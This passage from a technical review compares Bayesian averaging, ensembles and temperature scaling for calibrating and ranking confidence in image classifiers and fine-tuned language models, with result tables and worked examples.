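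| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 11 million | Accuracy | 0.90 (deep ensemble) | 0.91 |
| Vision Transformer, Imagenette | 22 million | Log predictive density | −0.99 (deep ensemble) | −0.77 |
| Vision Transformer, Imagenette | 22 million | Accuracy | 0.77 (deep ensemble) | 0.77 |
| Wide convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 73 million | NLL | 0.56 (weight averaging) | 0.31 |
| Wide convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 73 million | Calibration error | 0.014 (weight averaging) | 0.005 |

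For the ResNet, the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the true classes rose from 0.74 to 0.77. The Vision Transformer improved more, at the same accuracy, so the sampled networks distributed their probabilities better. The calibration result for the largest network is less informative about sampling as an alternative to ensembles, because the comparison was with stochastic weight averaging, which averages the weights along one training run and predicts with a single network.

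Sampling still makes prediction slow, because every saved network has to process every new input. Sommer and Rügamer estimate that prediction can take up to 1,000 times as long as with a single network, even when ten processor cores share the work. They propose compressing the samples into a smaller set, but call this an open research problem. They also concede that nobody can guarantee convergence for large networks, and that minibatch samplers are very sensitive to their settings.

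Kim, Nam and colleagues (2025) are less favourable about minibatch sampling in *Parameter Expanded Stochastic Gradient Markov Chain Monte Carlo*. They write that deep ensembles usually have better accuracy and uncertainty estimates when training time is no concern, because successive samples from one chain are too similar. They make the samples more varied by training each weight matrix as a product of several matrices, which they multiply together before making predictions. Starting chains from independently trained networks also makes the samples more varied. The gain over a plain ensemble must then come from sampling around each network, which Jordahn and colleagues found unhelpful in large ensembles when they used Gaussians. Samples from a chain may do better because they are not restricted to a Gaussian shape.

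### Weighted populations of networks

Sequential Monte Carlo is another way to sample the posterior. It keeps a population of networks and changes each one's share of the average as it runs. In *Humble your Overconfident Networks*, Millard, Zhao and colleagues (2025) start from trained networks and move each one with Hamiltonian steps on small batches. After each round, they multiply each network's share by its likelihood on the training data, raised to the power $1/T$. They draw a new population in proportion to the shares if a few networks come to dominate the average.

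On CIFAR-10, the method had an ECE of 0.050, compared with 0.054 for a deep ensemble of five and 0.066 for a single network. The ensemble was more accurate than the method (93.7% against 91.2%) and had a lower NLL (0.254 against 0.309). The method's advantage in calibration was greater on STL-10, a set of photographs from a different source with nearly the same classes. Its ECE there was 0.075 and the ensemble's was 0.208, although the ensemble was again more accurate.

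These results do not show that the exact posterior is well calibrated. Millard and colleagues set $T$ to the number of training examples, which flattens the likelihood, although they describe their target as a cold posterior, which would sharpen it. At $T = 1$ with 50,000 examples, two networks whose average training losses are 0.01 and 0.05 differ in likelihood by a factor of $e^{2000}$. At their temperature, the factor is 1.04 per round, so the population stays varied almost regardless of how well each network fits. They also found that the validation loss could rise if the sampler ran for too long, and they stopped it by hand. The validation data therefore helped determine how far the networks moved from their starting points, and so how much confidence the average lost.

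## Averaging compared with simple rescaling, on the inputs the network gets wrong

Temperature scaling corrects a network's confidence by dividing all the logits by one number $T$, and it needs no distribution over weights. Fitting $T$ takes very little computation, and prediction still needs only one network. Bayesian averaging is therefore worth the extra computation only if it achieves something that temperature scaling cannot.

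### One number for every input

To fit $T$, one computes the network's logits on held-out labelled examples and chooses the value that minimises the NLL there. The NLL is a convex function of $1/T$, so a simple search finds the minimum. With two classes, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\sum_i |z_i|\,(c_i - a_i) = 0$$

where $c_i = \sigma(|z_i|/T)$ is the confidence after scaling, and $a_i$ is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. Confidence then matches accuracy on average over the held-out examples, with more weight on those with large logits.

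$T$ must be above 1 to correct overconfidence and below 1 to correct underconfidence. *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026) reports underconfidence in networks that classify brain tumours on MRI scans. Label smoothing during training had pushed their confidence below their accuracy. A fitted $T$ below 1 reduced the ECE from about 0.07 to between 0.016 and 0.020.

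With two classes, temperature scaling cannot change which of two inputs has the higher confidence, because $\sigma(|z|/T)$ rises with $|z|$ for every $T$, but averaging can, because the logit variance differs between inputs. Suppose one input has a logit of 3 with variance 1, and another has a logit of 4 with variance 10. The trained network is more confident about the second (0.982 against 0.953), and remains so at every temperature. After averaging, the confidences are 0.927 for the first and 0.858 for the second. This change in order helps if the network makes more mistakes on inputs with a high logit variance. If the variance is unrelated to mistakes, the change in order is arbitrary.

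With more classes, temperature scaling can also change the order of inputs by confidence. Suppose that, among 100 classes, one input has logits of 1 and 0 for two classes and −20 for the rest, while another has a logit of 5 for one class and 0 for the other 99. At $T = 1$ their confidences are 0.73 and 0.60. At $T = 0.5$ they are 0.88 and 0.996. The order reverses because the lower temperature shrinks the combined share of the second input's 99 less likely classes. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, describe this effect as real but usually small. They argue that a better order normally requires new information about each input, such as the predictions of several networks.

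### Calibration and the separation of errors

A classifier's confidence can match its accuracy overall without being lower on the inputs it gets wrong. The table describes three invented two-class classifiers that each classify 80 of 100 test inputs correctly. The ECE is computed by grouping predictions into ten confidence ranges of equal width.

| Classifier | Confidence on the 80 right answers | Confidence on the 20 errors | ECE |
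|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 on all | 0.80 on all | 0 |
| B | 0.96 on 48, 0.64 on 32 | 0.96 on 2, 0.64 on 18 | 0 |
| C | 0.99 on all | 0.95 on all | 0.18 |

Classifier A's confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check, even though the classifier is perfectly calibrated. Classifier C is badly overconfident, but checking every answer with confidence below 0.97 would catch all its errors. Temperature scaling with the best $T$, about 2.35, lowers C's confidence to 0.88 on right answers and 0.78 on errors. The errors are still just as easy to separate from the right answers, but 0.78 is far too high for answers that are always wrong.

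For a calibrated classifier, the two goals have an exact connection. A prediction with confidence $c$ is wrong with probability $1-c$. If the accuracy is $a$, the mean confidence on errors is therefore

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[c(1-c)]}{1-a} = a - \frac{\text{Var}(c)}{1-a}$$

and the mean confidence on right answers is $a + \text{Var}(c)/a$. For B, the variance is 0.0256, which gives 0.672 on errors and 0.832 on right answers. Between two calibrated classifiers with the same accuracy, the one whose confidence varies more from input to input has the lower mean confidence on its errors.

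Two measures describe how well confidence separates errors from right answers. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen error, counting ties as half. It is 0.5 for A, 0.75 for B and 1 for C.

A risk–coverage curve describes a system that answers only when its confidence is high enough and refers the other inputs to a person. Coverage is the fraction of inputs it answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. At 50% coverage, the risk is 20% for A, 4% for B and zero for C. The area under the curve (AURC) is the average risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. AURC is 0.20 for A, 0.089 for B and 0.021 for C.

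Even C's perfect order does not give an AURC of zero, because at full coverage the system has to answer the inputs it gets wrong. With error rate $r$, the lowest possible value is

$$\text{AURC}_{\text{best}} = r + (1-r)\log(1-r)$$

A random order gives $r$. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, use these two values to normalise the measure:

$$\text{NAURC} = \frac{\text{AURC} - \text{AURC}_{\text{best}}}{r - \text{AURC}_{\text{best}}}$$

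This is 0 for a perfect order and 1 for a random one. Classifier B scores 0.38.

Which method scores better can depend on the measure. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that AUROC does not account for accuracy, so a method can improve its score by making extra mistakes that are easy to spot. In their experiments, ConfidNet, an added network that learns to predict the probability of the true class, had a better AUROC on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than averaging over dropout samples. But the dropout classifier made fewer mistakes and had the better AURC on both datasets.

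### Averaging over dropout

Jaeger and colleagues compared many ways of scoring confidence on six image datasets, using small convolutional networks and a pretrained Vision Transformer. They tested Monte Carlo dropout with 50 samples per image, but not deep ensembles or the Laplace approximation. The table gives some of their AURC values, multiplied by 1,000.

| Test images | Convolutional, softmax | Convolutional, dropout average | Transformer, softmax | Transformer, dropout average |
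|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 5.62 | 5.23 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 93.0 | 81.4 | 9.77 | 18.2 |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 70.2 | 67.0 | 14.2 | 13.7 |
| CIFAR-100, unseen subclasses | 230 | 217 | 70.0 | 76.3 |
| Wild animals, ordinary | 62.3 | 52.6 | 86.1 | 113 |
| Wild animals, shifted | 69.5 | 65.9 | 70.6 | 145 |
| Tissue samples, ordinary | 10.1 | 6.93 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
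| Tissue samples, shifted | 143 | 151 | 62.5 | 304 |

On ordinary images, the dropout average was usually a little better than plain softmax confidence. Under shift, it helped the convolutional networks in most cases but hurt the Transformer, sometimes badly. Part of each difference may come from a change in accuracy rather than in how the predictions were ranked. Across all the shifts tested, no method from the literature consistently beat softmax confidence.

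Disagreement among the sampled networks predicts errors less well than their averaged confidence does. For the convolutional network on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, ranking by mutual information, which measures disagreement, gave an AURC of 88.2, compared with 81.4 for averaged confidence (lower is better). *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) found the same for an ensemble, with an AURC of 0.045 for mutual information, 0.036 for the variance of the predictions and 0.031 for confidence. This makes sense because averaged confidence also reflects label noise, which disagreement leaves out.

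*Can we trust our models?* proves that the spread of the individual predictions gives no information about the label beyond their average if, for every possible distribution of those predictions, the average equals the actual frequency of the label. Disagreement can then improve the ranking only by changing the average. If the spread helps predict errors among inputs with the same average, the model is miscalibrated in this stricter sense, even if its ECE is zero.

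Saturated probabilities can also distort the ranking through rounding. A computer using 32-bit numbers stores a probability of 0.999999999 as exactly 1, so many predictions are tied. Jaeger and colleagues found that rounding affected 82% of the Transformer's predictions on CIFAR-10. Its AUROC for detecting errors was 0.859 with 32-bit numbers and 0.949 with 64-bit numbers. Dividing the logits by a temperature before applying softmax also reduces the rounding. Researchers who don't account for rounding could attribute to averaging an improvement that more precise arithmetic would have given the single network.

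### Getting a better ranking from one network

Cattelan and Silva studied how much they could improve a single network's ranking using only its logits. They took 84 trained ImageNet classifiers, tuned each scoring method on 5,000 held-out images and tested it on the other 45,000. They left out ensembles, partly because of evidence that ensembles are better predictors rather than a special source of uncertainty estimates.

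One of their methods chooses the temperature that minimises the AURC instead of the NLL. Another rescales each input's logits by their own size and uses the largest result as the confidence score:

$$\max_k \frac{z_k - \bar{z}}{\lVert z - \bar{z} \rVert_p}, \qquad \lVert u \rVert_p = \Bigl(\sum_k |u_k|^p\Bigr)^{1/p}$$

Here $\bar{z}$ is the mean of the logits, and the held-out images determine the power $p$. The divisor differs between inputs, so this method can change the order of the inputs when there are more than two classes. With only two classes, the formula gives every input the same score.

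The gains were largest for EfficientNet-V2-XL, an accurate network whose confidence poorly predicted its errors. With ordinary softmax confidence, its risk stayed above 5% no matter how few inputs it answered. After tuning, it could answer 55% of inputs with a risk of 2%. The table gives the NAURC for this network and for VGG16, an older, less accurate network.

| Confidence score | EfficientNet-V2-XL | VGG16 |
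|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.440 | 0.184 |
| Softmax, temperature chosen by NLL | 0.351 | 0.185 |
| Softmax, temperature chosen by AURC | 0.196 | 0.184 |
| Largest normalised logit | 0.169 | 0.202 |

Tuning considerably improved 58 of the 84 classifiers, while the others, like VGG16, gained almost nothing. After tuning, a classifier's accuracy almost completely determined its AURC.

The networks with the worst rankings tended to be underconfident. Cattelan and Silva suspect the cause is label smoothing and mixup, which both train on softened labels. These networks give too much probability to unlikely classes, and a low temperature or a large $p$ reduces the influence of those classes. Choosing the temperature by NLL gave the best calibration but only small gains in ranking, as measured by NAURC. Someone who compares an averaging method with a single network should therefore tune the single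 network for ranking or calibration, depending on which they are measuring.

### Ensembles against a rescaled network

In *Torch-Uncertainty*, Lafage, Laurent and colleagues (2025) trained three Vision Transformers on ImageNet and compared one network with the ensemble of three, each with and without temperature scaling.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | AURC | Coverage at 5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
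| One network | 80.7% | 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.0500 | 64.2% |
| One network, rescaled | 80.7% | 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.0499 | 64.2% |
| Ensemble | 82.2% | 0.03 | 0.65 | 0.0444 | 67.6% |
| Ensemble, rescaled | 82.2% | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.0441 | 67.9% |

The single network was already well calibrated, so rescaling had little to correct. Averaging made calibration worse, as expected when calibrated networks disagree. After rescaling, the single network and the ensemble were equally well calibrated, each with an ECE of 0.01.

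The ensemble kept its advantage in AURC, so someone using it would meet fewer undetected errors, but nearly all of that advantage came from higher accuracy. These figures give an NAURC of about 0.172 for the rescaled network and 0.169 for the rescaled ensemble, which means the ensemble ranked its predictions only slightly better.

Lafage and colleagues found a larger difference in a second task, labelling every pixel of a street scene. An ensemble of four networks had an AURC of 0.0063, compared with 0.0079 for one network, and the NAURC fell from about 0.094 to 0.084. The ensemble's ECE was about three times the single network's, so it ranked its predictions better but was less well calibrated. Monte Carlo dropout did worse than the single network on both measures, with an AURC of 0.0101.

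Rabanser and Papernot compared the same remedies on CIFAR-100 and found that temperature scaling improved the ECE but hardly changed the ranking, while ensembles of five networks improved the ranking most. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) gives matching results for photographs of cars. The gap in this table is the loss of accuracy compared with a perfect ranking, averaged over all levels of coverage.

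| Network | ECE, single | ECE, rescaled | ECE, ensemble | Gap, single | Gap, rescaled | Gap, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | 0.110 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.176 | 0.177 | 0.159 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.040 | 0.027 | 0.025 | 0.030 | 0.029 | 0.022 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.015 | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.020 |

Rescaling matched or nearly matched the ensemble's calibration, but only the ensemble reduced the gap. It is uncertain how much of this reduction comes from a better ordering of inputs by confidence, because ensembles are usually more accurate than their members, and the gap tends to be smaller for more accurate classifiers. Cattelan and Silva normalise the gap because of this dependence on accuracy.

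Last-layer Laplace lowered confidence on house numbers but barely improved their separation from CIFAR-10 images, so a large drop in confidence can leave how inputs rank by confidence almost unchanged.

### When the test data change

A temperature fitted to ordinary images may be wrong for shifted ones. Cattelan and Silva cite 2019 work by Ovadia and colleagues as evidence that calibration can suffer under shift, especially after temperature scaling. In medical imaging, *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 studies, of which only 19 reported any measure of calibration. Their median ECE was 0.08 on internal test data and 0.17 under shift.

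Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, tested averaging and rescaling on natural shifts, such as new scanners, hospitals and locations, in eight tasks. They trained 420 networks and built ensembles of three. Ensembles were better calibrated under shift than single networks, whichever correction the researchers applied, so averaging still helped after rescaling.

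Rescaling each network before averaging gave better calibration on shifted data, while rescaling the averaged prediction often gave better calibration on ordinary data. A likely reason is that averaging calibrated networks produces an underconfident ensemble, and rescaling after averaging removes that underconfidence. This helps on ordinary data, but on shifted data the underconfidence would have offset some of the overconfidence that appears when accuracy falls.

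A single network can gain a similar margin without averaging. Roschewitz and colleagues added photographs of textures, unrelated to any of the tasks, to the held-out data used to fit the temperature. About one texture image for every ten ordinary ones worked well. This improved single networks' calibration under shift but often worsened it on ordinary data. For ensembles, it often worsened calibration on both shifted and ordinary data, presumably because it further lowered confidence that averaging had already reduced.

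Confidence rankings also get worse under shift. Rabanser and Papernot found that as the shift became stronger, accuracy at a given coverage fell further below what a perfect ranking would achieve. Cattelan and Silva's tuned scores still kept their advantage over softmax confidence. A ResNet-50 was right on 80.8% of clean images but only 58.9% of moderately corrupted ones. By declining to answer on the corrupted images with the lowest scores, it could get back to 80.8% accuracy while answering 52.3% of them with softmax confidence, 55.9% with a temperature tuned for AURC and 58.6% with the normalised logit. Cattelan and Silva had tuned the latter two scores on clean images only.

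### Rescaling the disagreement as well

An ensemble offers a second quantity to adjust, the amount of disagreement between its members. *JUCAL* introduces a method that fits this together with the temperature. If $f_m$ is the logit vector of member $m$ and $\bar{f}$ is the mean over all $M$ members, the prediction is

$$\bar{p} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\bar{f} + c_2\,(f_m - \bar{f})}{c_1}\right)$$

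The constant $c_1$ is a temperature for every member, and $c_2$ scales the differences between members. A grid search selects the pair with the lowest NLL on held-out data. The method rescales each member and then averages when $c_2 = 1$, and uses only the mean logits when $c_2 = 0$.

Suppose two networks both give one input a logit of 2, but give another input logits of 5 and −1. The mean logit is 2 for both inputs. The table shows the class probability under different corrections.

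| Correction | Members agree | Members disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| Average, then $T = 0.8$ | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| Average, then $T = 1.25$ | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| Joint correction, $c_1 = 0.8$, $c_2 = 2$ | 0.92 | 0.50 |

A single temperature applied after averaging moves both probabilities toward one half or both away from it. The joint correction raises confidence where the networks agree and lowers it where they disagree. This is useful because how much the networks disagree depends on choices such as the learning rate, the batch size and whether each network sees all the training data.

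The main experiments used fine-tuned language models on six text classification tasks, each with a full and a reduced training set. The joint correction lowered the NLL by up to 15% compared with existing calibration methods. On most datasets, five networks with the joint correction did better than 50 networks with a single temperature applied after averaging, and needed about a tenth of the computation for prediction. The joint correction also improved the ranking measures on most datasets, but the single temperature had no effect on them.

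*Confidence—Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (Xu, Arias-Londoño and Godino-Llorente, 2026) applies a similar idea to variational networks. It uses two temperatures for predictions with different combinations of confidence and uncertainty, and changes the training loss to penalise confident errors and uncertain correct answers. It reports better calibration on chest X-rays, retinal photographs and skin lesions.

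Both methods rely on labelled held-out data, and the experiments with the joint correction used rather large held-out sets. Such data can be used to estimate how much weight to give disagreement among members on familiar inputs, but the right weight may differ under shift. No value of $c_2$ can correct a confident mistake that all members share.

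## Fine-tuned language models

Pretrained language models learn from so much text that their next-token probabilities are often fairly well calibrated. Fine-tuning trains such a model further on one task, usually with far less data, and often makes it overconfident. In *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, which has 7 billion weights, on the 640 two-choice questions in the WinoGrande-S training set. After 5,000 training steps, the model answered 67.4% of the test questions correctly, with an ECE of 31.2%. Its NLL was 3.15, far worse than the 0.69 it would have scored by giving each answer a probability of 50%.

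At four examples per step, this training went through the 640 examples about 31 times. The same number of steps made only about two passes through BoolQ, a set of 9,430 yes/no questions, and the ECE there was 4.0%. This is consistent with the earlier explanation that logits keep growing after the model classifies every training example correctly. But the two datasets differ in both size and number of passes, so the comparison does not separate the effects of the two.

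Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, measured newer models, from the Qwen3 family, before and after fine-tuning.

| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | NLL before | NLL after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande-S | 51.1% | 76.0% | 1.66 | 2.61 |
| Questions about radiology images | 78.9% | 89.2% | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics problems with diagrams | 50.2% | 51.3% | 1.75 | 4.76 |
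| Matching a formula to a plot | 67.3% | 96.6% | 1.92 | 0.09 |

Accuracy rose on all four tasks, but the negative log-likelihood (NLL) got worse on three of them. On WinoGrande-S, the NLL was worse than guessing even before fine-tuning, so pretraining does not guarantee calibration on every task.

### Low-rank adapters

Changing all the weights of a large model takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps each pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and trains only a small addition to it, called an adapter:

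$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ is 4,096 × 4,096, $B$ might be 4,096 × 8 and $A$ might be 8 × 4,096. The adapter would then have 65,536 weights, compared with 16.8 million in $W_0$. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins with the unchanged pretrained model. With adapters on some of its matrices, Llama-2-7B has about 6 million weights to train, less than 0.1% of the total.

A distribution with one variance per adapter weight needs only 6 million extra numbers, but a full covariance matrix would still be far too large.

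A distribution over the adapter's weights can represent uncertainty about what the fine-tuning examples imply, but it leaves the pretrained weights fixed at a single set of values. All the sampled models therefore share those values, along with any mistakes that no plausible adapter corrects.

### What each method makes random

Yang and colleagues' method, Laplace-LoRA, fits a Gaussian over $A$ and $B$ after ordinary training, using Kronecker-factored curvature and the linearised model. For each adapter matrix, one Kronecker factor is 8 × 8, but the other is 4,096 × 4,096, as large as the pretrained matrix, so the method stores a low-rank version of it. In their tests, computing the curvature added 1% to 5% to memory use and 2% to 14% to training time. To make predictions, they sample logits from the resulting Gaussian, which worked considerably better than Gibbs's extension of the two-class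 formula.

*BLoB* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) learns the distribution during training with mean-field variational inference. Each entry of $A$ has its own mean and variance, while $B$ has ordinary trained values. Making $B$ random as well would cause large fluctuations early in training, when its mean is still zero. The entries of $A$ vary independently, but weights in the same column of the full weight matrix vary together because that column of $BA$ depends on a single column of $A$.

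Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models*, avoid further training. Their method, TFB, adds Gaussian noise to $A$ in a trained adapter and searches for the largest noise scale that keeps the loss on a chosen dataset within a tolerance. They prove that under mild conditions this search is equivalent to a generalised form of variational inference, but the user still has to choose the tolerance. The default allows the NLL to change by 0.3%. A relative tolerance like this is very strict for an adapter that has memorised its training data, because a training loss of 0.01, for instance, can change by only 0.00003. Shi and colleagues note that an overfitted adapter can usually take a larger tolerance.

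TFB also handles a scaling problem like the one in ReLU networks. Doubling $B$ and halving $A$ leaves $BA$ unchanged, but the same noise in $A$ would then have twice the effect on the full weights. TFB divides the noise in each direction by the corresponding singular value of $B$, so its effect no longer depends on how the scale is split between $B$ and $A$.

ScalaBL, by some of the researchers behind *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, makes far fewer numbers random. It inserts a short random vector $s$ between the two adapter matrices:

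$$W = W_0 + B\, \text{diag}(s)\, A$$

With eight entries in $s$, training learns eight variances for each weight matrix, whereas BLoB learns 32,768 for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. The drawback is that the sampled adapters can differ only in how strongly they use eight fixed components.

Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian-LoRA*, make both $A$ and $B$ random, each through a small matrix $U$, called an inducing matrix. In the main experiments $U$ is 9 × 9. For $A$, the distribution is

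$$A \mid U \sim \mathcal{N}\bigl(T_r\, U\, T_c,\; \lambda^2 \Sigma\bigr)$$

where $T_r$ and $T_c$ are learned matrices that expand $U$ to the size of $A$. The distribution of $U$ starts as a Gaussian and passes through a normalising flow, a learned invertible function that gives it a more flexible shape. If $U$ has only one possible value and $\lambda$ goes to zero, every draw gives the same adapter. Ordinary LoRA is thus the point-mass case of this method.

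*BaRA* (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also makes the randomness depend on the input. Its priors put most of their probability near zero, so each input activates only some of the adapter's components. The input-dependent part is meant to capture noise in the data, so its spread should not count as uncertainty about the weights.

### Results for Llama-2-7B

Lin and colleagues compared several methods on six sets of common-sense, science and reading questions. Each cell gives accuracy (%), ECE (%) and NLL, in that order. The first column includes the number of training examples.

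| Questions | Ordinary LoRA | Temperature scaling | Laplace-LoRA | BLoB | Bayesian-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande-S (640) | 68.0 / 30.8 / 2.75 | 67.0 / 12.8 / 0.68 | 66.9 / 7.8 / 0.66 | 69.1 / 9.4 / 0.63 | 70.9 / 4.9 / 0.79 |
| ARC-Challenge (1,120) | 64.9 / 26.1 / 1.64 | 64.9 / 4.6 / 0.90 | 66.9 / 7.5 / 0.86 | 68.8 / 9.6 / 0.78 | 68.9 / 9.2 / 0.77 |
| ARC-Easy (2,250) | 85.2 / 8.9 / 0.54 | 85.2 / 4.7 / 0.43 | 85.4 / 3.4 / 0.41 | 85.6 / 3.6 / 0.40 | 85.9 / 5.3 / 0.38 |
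| WinoGrande-M (2,560) | 73.7 / 24.9 / 2.43 | 73.7 / 6.3 / 0.58 | 73.7 / 4.8 / 0.55 | 73.7 / 3.0 / 0.54 | 74.3 / 3.0 / 0.62 |
| OpenBookQA (4,960) | 77.7 / 9.8 / 0.71 | 77.7 / 7.2 / 0.67 | 78.1 / 3.5 / 0.62 | 81.5 / 3.8 / 0.50 | 81.6 / 5.7 / 0.49 |
| BoolQ (9,430) | 85.8 / 7.4 / 0.43 | 85.8 / 2.5 / 0.35 | 85.8 / 1.9 / 0.34 | 87.0 / 1.4 / 0.31 | 86.1 / 2.1 / 0.29 |

Averaged over the six sets, the ECE is 18.0% for ordinary LoRA, 6.4% with temperature scaling and about 5% for each of the three Bayesian methods. Temperature scaling gives nearly nine tenths of the largest reduction by fitting a single number. BLoB and Bayesian-LoRA are also more accurate on most of the sets, which improves their NLL.

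WinoGrande-S remains difficult for every method in the table. Using a method's overall accuracy as its confidence on every question would give an NLL between 0.60 and 0.64, depending on that accuracy, and no method achieves a lower NLL than its own baseline.

Laplace-LoRA has a clearer advantage when there are no held-out labels for fitting a temperature. Yang and colleagues chose the prior variance by maximising the evidence on the training set, and reduced the ECE on WinoGrande-S from 31.2% to 2.1% and the NLL from 3.15 to 0.60. An ensemble of three adapters had an ECE of 24.7% and an NLL of 2.46, and Monte Carlo dropout did worse than the ensemble. Restricting the Gaussian to the output layer's adapter gave an ECE of 22.8%, so most of the improvement required uncertainty in the earlier layers too.

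All the methods did worse under distribution shift. Yang and colleagues took models fine-tuned on OpenBookQA and tested them on law questions, where accuracy was about 37%. Laplace-LoRA lowered the ECE from 35.2% to 24.7%, which is still very large. In Lin and colleagues' comparison, the average ECE over computer science, engineering, law and health questions was about 18% with temperature scaling, 17% with Laplace-LoRA, 19% with BLoB and 15% with Bayesian-LoRA. The results for temperature scaling varied by around five percentage points between runs, so most of these differences are small by comparison.

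### Where the improvement comes from

Bayesian-LoRA also trains with label smoothing of 0.1, which by itself discourages extreme confidence. Lin and colleagues write that all the methods use the same training settings, but their ECE and NLL figures for ordinary LoRA, temperature scaling and Laplace-LoRA are identical to those Yang and colleagues published earlier, including the standard deviations. Yang and colleagues mention no label smoothing, so they very probably trained these baselines without it. They also chose the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy, while Lin and colleagues chose the one with the lowest validation NLL, which favours stopping before the logits grow large.

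By a rough calculation, smoothing alone could account for most of the difference in NLL between ordinary LoRA and Bayesian-LoRA on WinoGrande-S, but only a small part of the difference in ECE. Ordinary LoRA had an NLL of 2.75 and an ECE of 30.8%, while Bayesian-LoRA had 0.79 and 4.9%. With two answers, smoothing of 0.1 sets the target for the correct one at 0.95. A model that was always 95% confident and right 70.9% of the time would have an NLL of 0.91 and an ECE of 24%.

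The scoring also differs. Yang and colleagues compare the logits of single answer tokens, such as A and B. Lin and colleagues describe applying softmax to the average log-probability per token of each answer's text. Suppose two four-token answers have total log-probabilities of −4 and −12. Softmax on the totals gives the first a probability of 0.9997, while softmax on the averages gives 0.88. When answers have equal length, averaging is the same as temperature scaling with $T$ equal to that length, here $T = 4$. This averaging may partly explain Bayesian-LoRA's lower confidence on datasets with longer answers.

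Lin and colleagues report no run without label smoothing. Their closest ablations are on OpenBookQA.

| Version of Bayesian-LoRA | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost a point mass, no flow | 77.8% | 9.8% | 0.70 |
| Random weights, no flow | 79.0% | 5.8% | 0.58 |
| Random weights, with flow | 81.6% | 5.7% | 0.49 |

If all three versions used the same smoothing and scoring, as the stated settings imply, the random weights produced nearly all of the reduction in ECE. The flow mainly improved accuracy. This is good evidence that the distribution contributes something, though from only one dataset.

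It does not separate the effect of averaging from that of training with random weights. In a test on encyclopedia text, the negative log-likelihood per token (lower is better) was 1.75 for ordinary LoRA, 1.71 for Bayesian-LoRA with one weight sample and 1.66 with two, which suggests that both the training and the averaging help.

Ordinary training settings also affect NLL and ECE. When Lin and colleagues tuned Bayesian-LoRA's learning rate and weight decay, its NLL on WinoGrande-S fell from 0.79 to 0.55. On WinoGrande-M, tuning lowered the NLL from 0.62 to 0.53 but raised the ECE from 3.0% to 7.9%. These changes are larger than many of the differences between the Bayesian methods.

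### Larger and newer models

Lin and colleagues also fine-tuned two larger models, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, on mathematics problems. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30 billion weights but uses only about 3 billion for each token. They measured accuracy on the final answers, and ECE and NLL on the predictions within the worked solutions.

| Method | 14B: accuracy | 14B: ECE | 14B: NLL | 30B: accuracy | 30B: ECE | 30B: NLL |
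|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 49.8% | 12.2% | 2.17 | 61.8% | 9.0% | 1.10 |
| Temperature scaling | 49.9% | 10.7% | 1.96 | 61.7% | 8.9% | 1.02 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 49.8% | 7.1% | 0.81 | 61.8% | 7.1% | 0.90 |
| BLoB | 47.2% | 8.4% | 1.21 | 60.4% | 7.2% | 0.99 |
| Bayesian-LoRA | 51.1% | 5.8% | 0.51 | 61.9% | 6.3% | 0.72 |

Temperature scaling helped little here, which suggests the overall size of the logits was not the main problem. Bayesian-LoRA's much lower NLL on the 14B model probably means it predicts the text of the solutions better, as well as being better calibrated.

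Qwen3-14B, a newer model than Llama-2-7B, had less calibration error to correct on multiple-choice questions. On ARC-Challenge, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 4.3% with ordinary LoRA and 3.3% with Bayesian-LoRA, at almost the same accuracy of about 91%. Llama-2-7B had an ECE of 26.1% on the same questions.

Samplawski and colleagues regard such datasets as poor tests because fine-tuning barely improves the model's accuracy on them. They tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights on OpenBookQA, and temperature scaling was competitive with BLoB and TFB at every size. On WinoGrande, the Bayesian methods had better uncertainty scores when the training set was small, but this advantage disappeared as the training set grew. One would expect this if the benefit comes from accounting for uncertainty that more data removes.

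Two other tests gave stronger reasons to use Bayesian methods. On radiology images with heavy noise added, ordinary LoRA stayed confident in its wrong answers, while BLoB, ScalaBL, TFB and Laplace-LoRA became less certain. But temperature scaling again did about as well as these methods.

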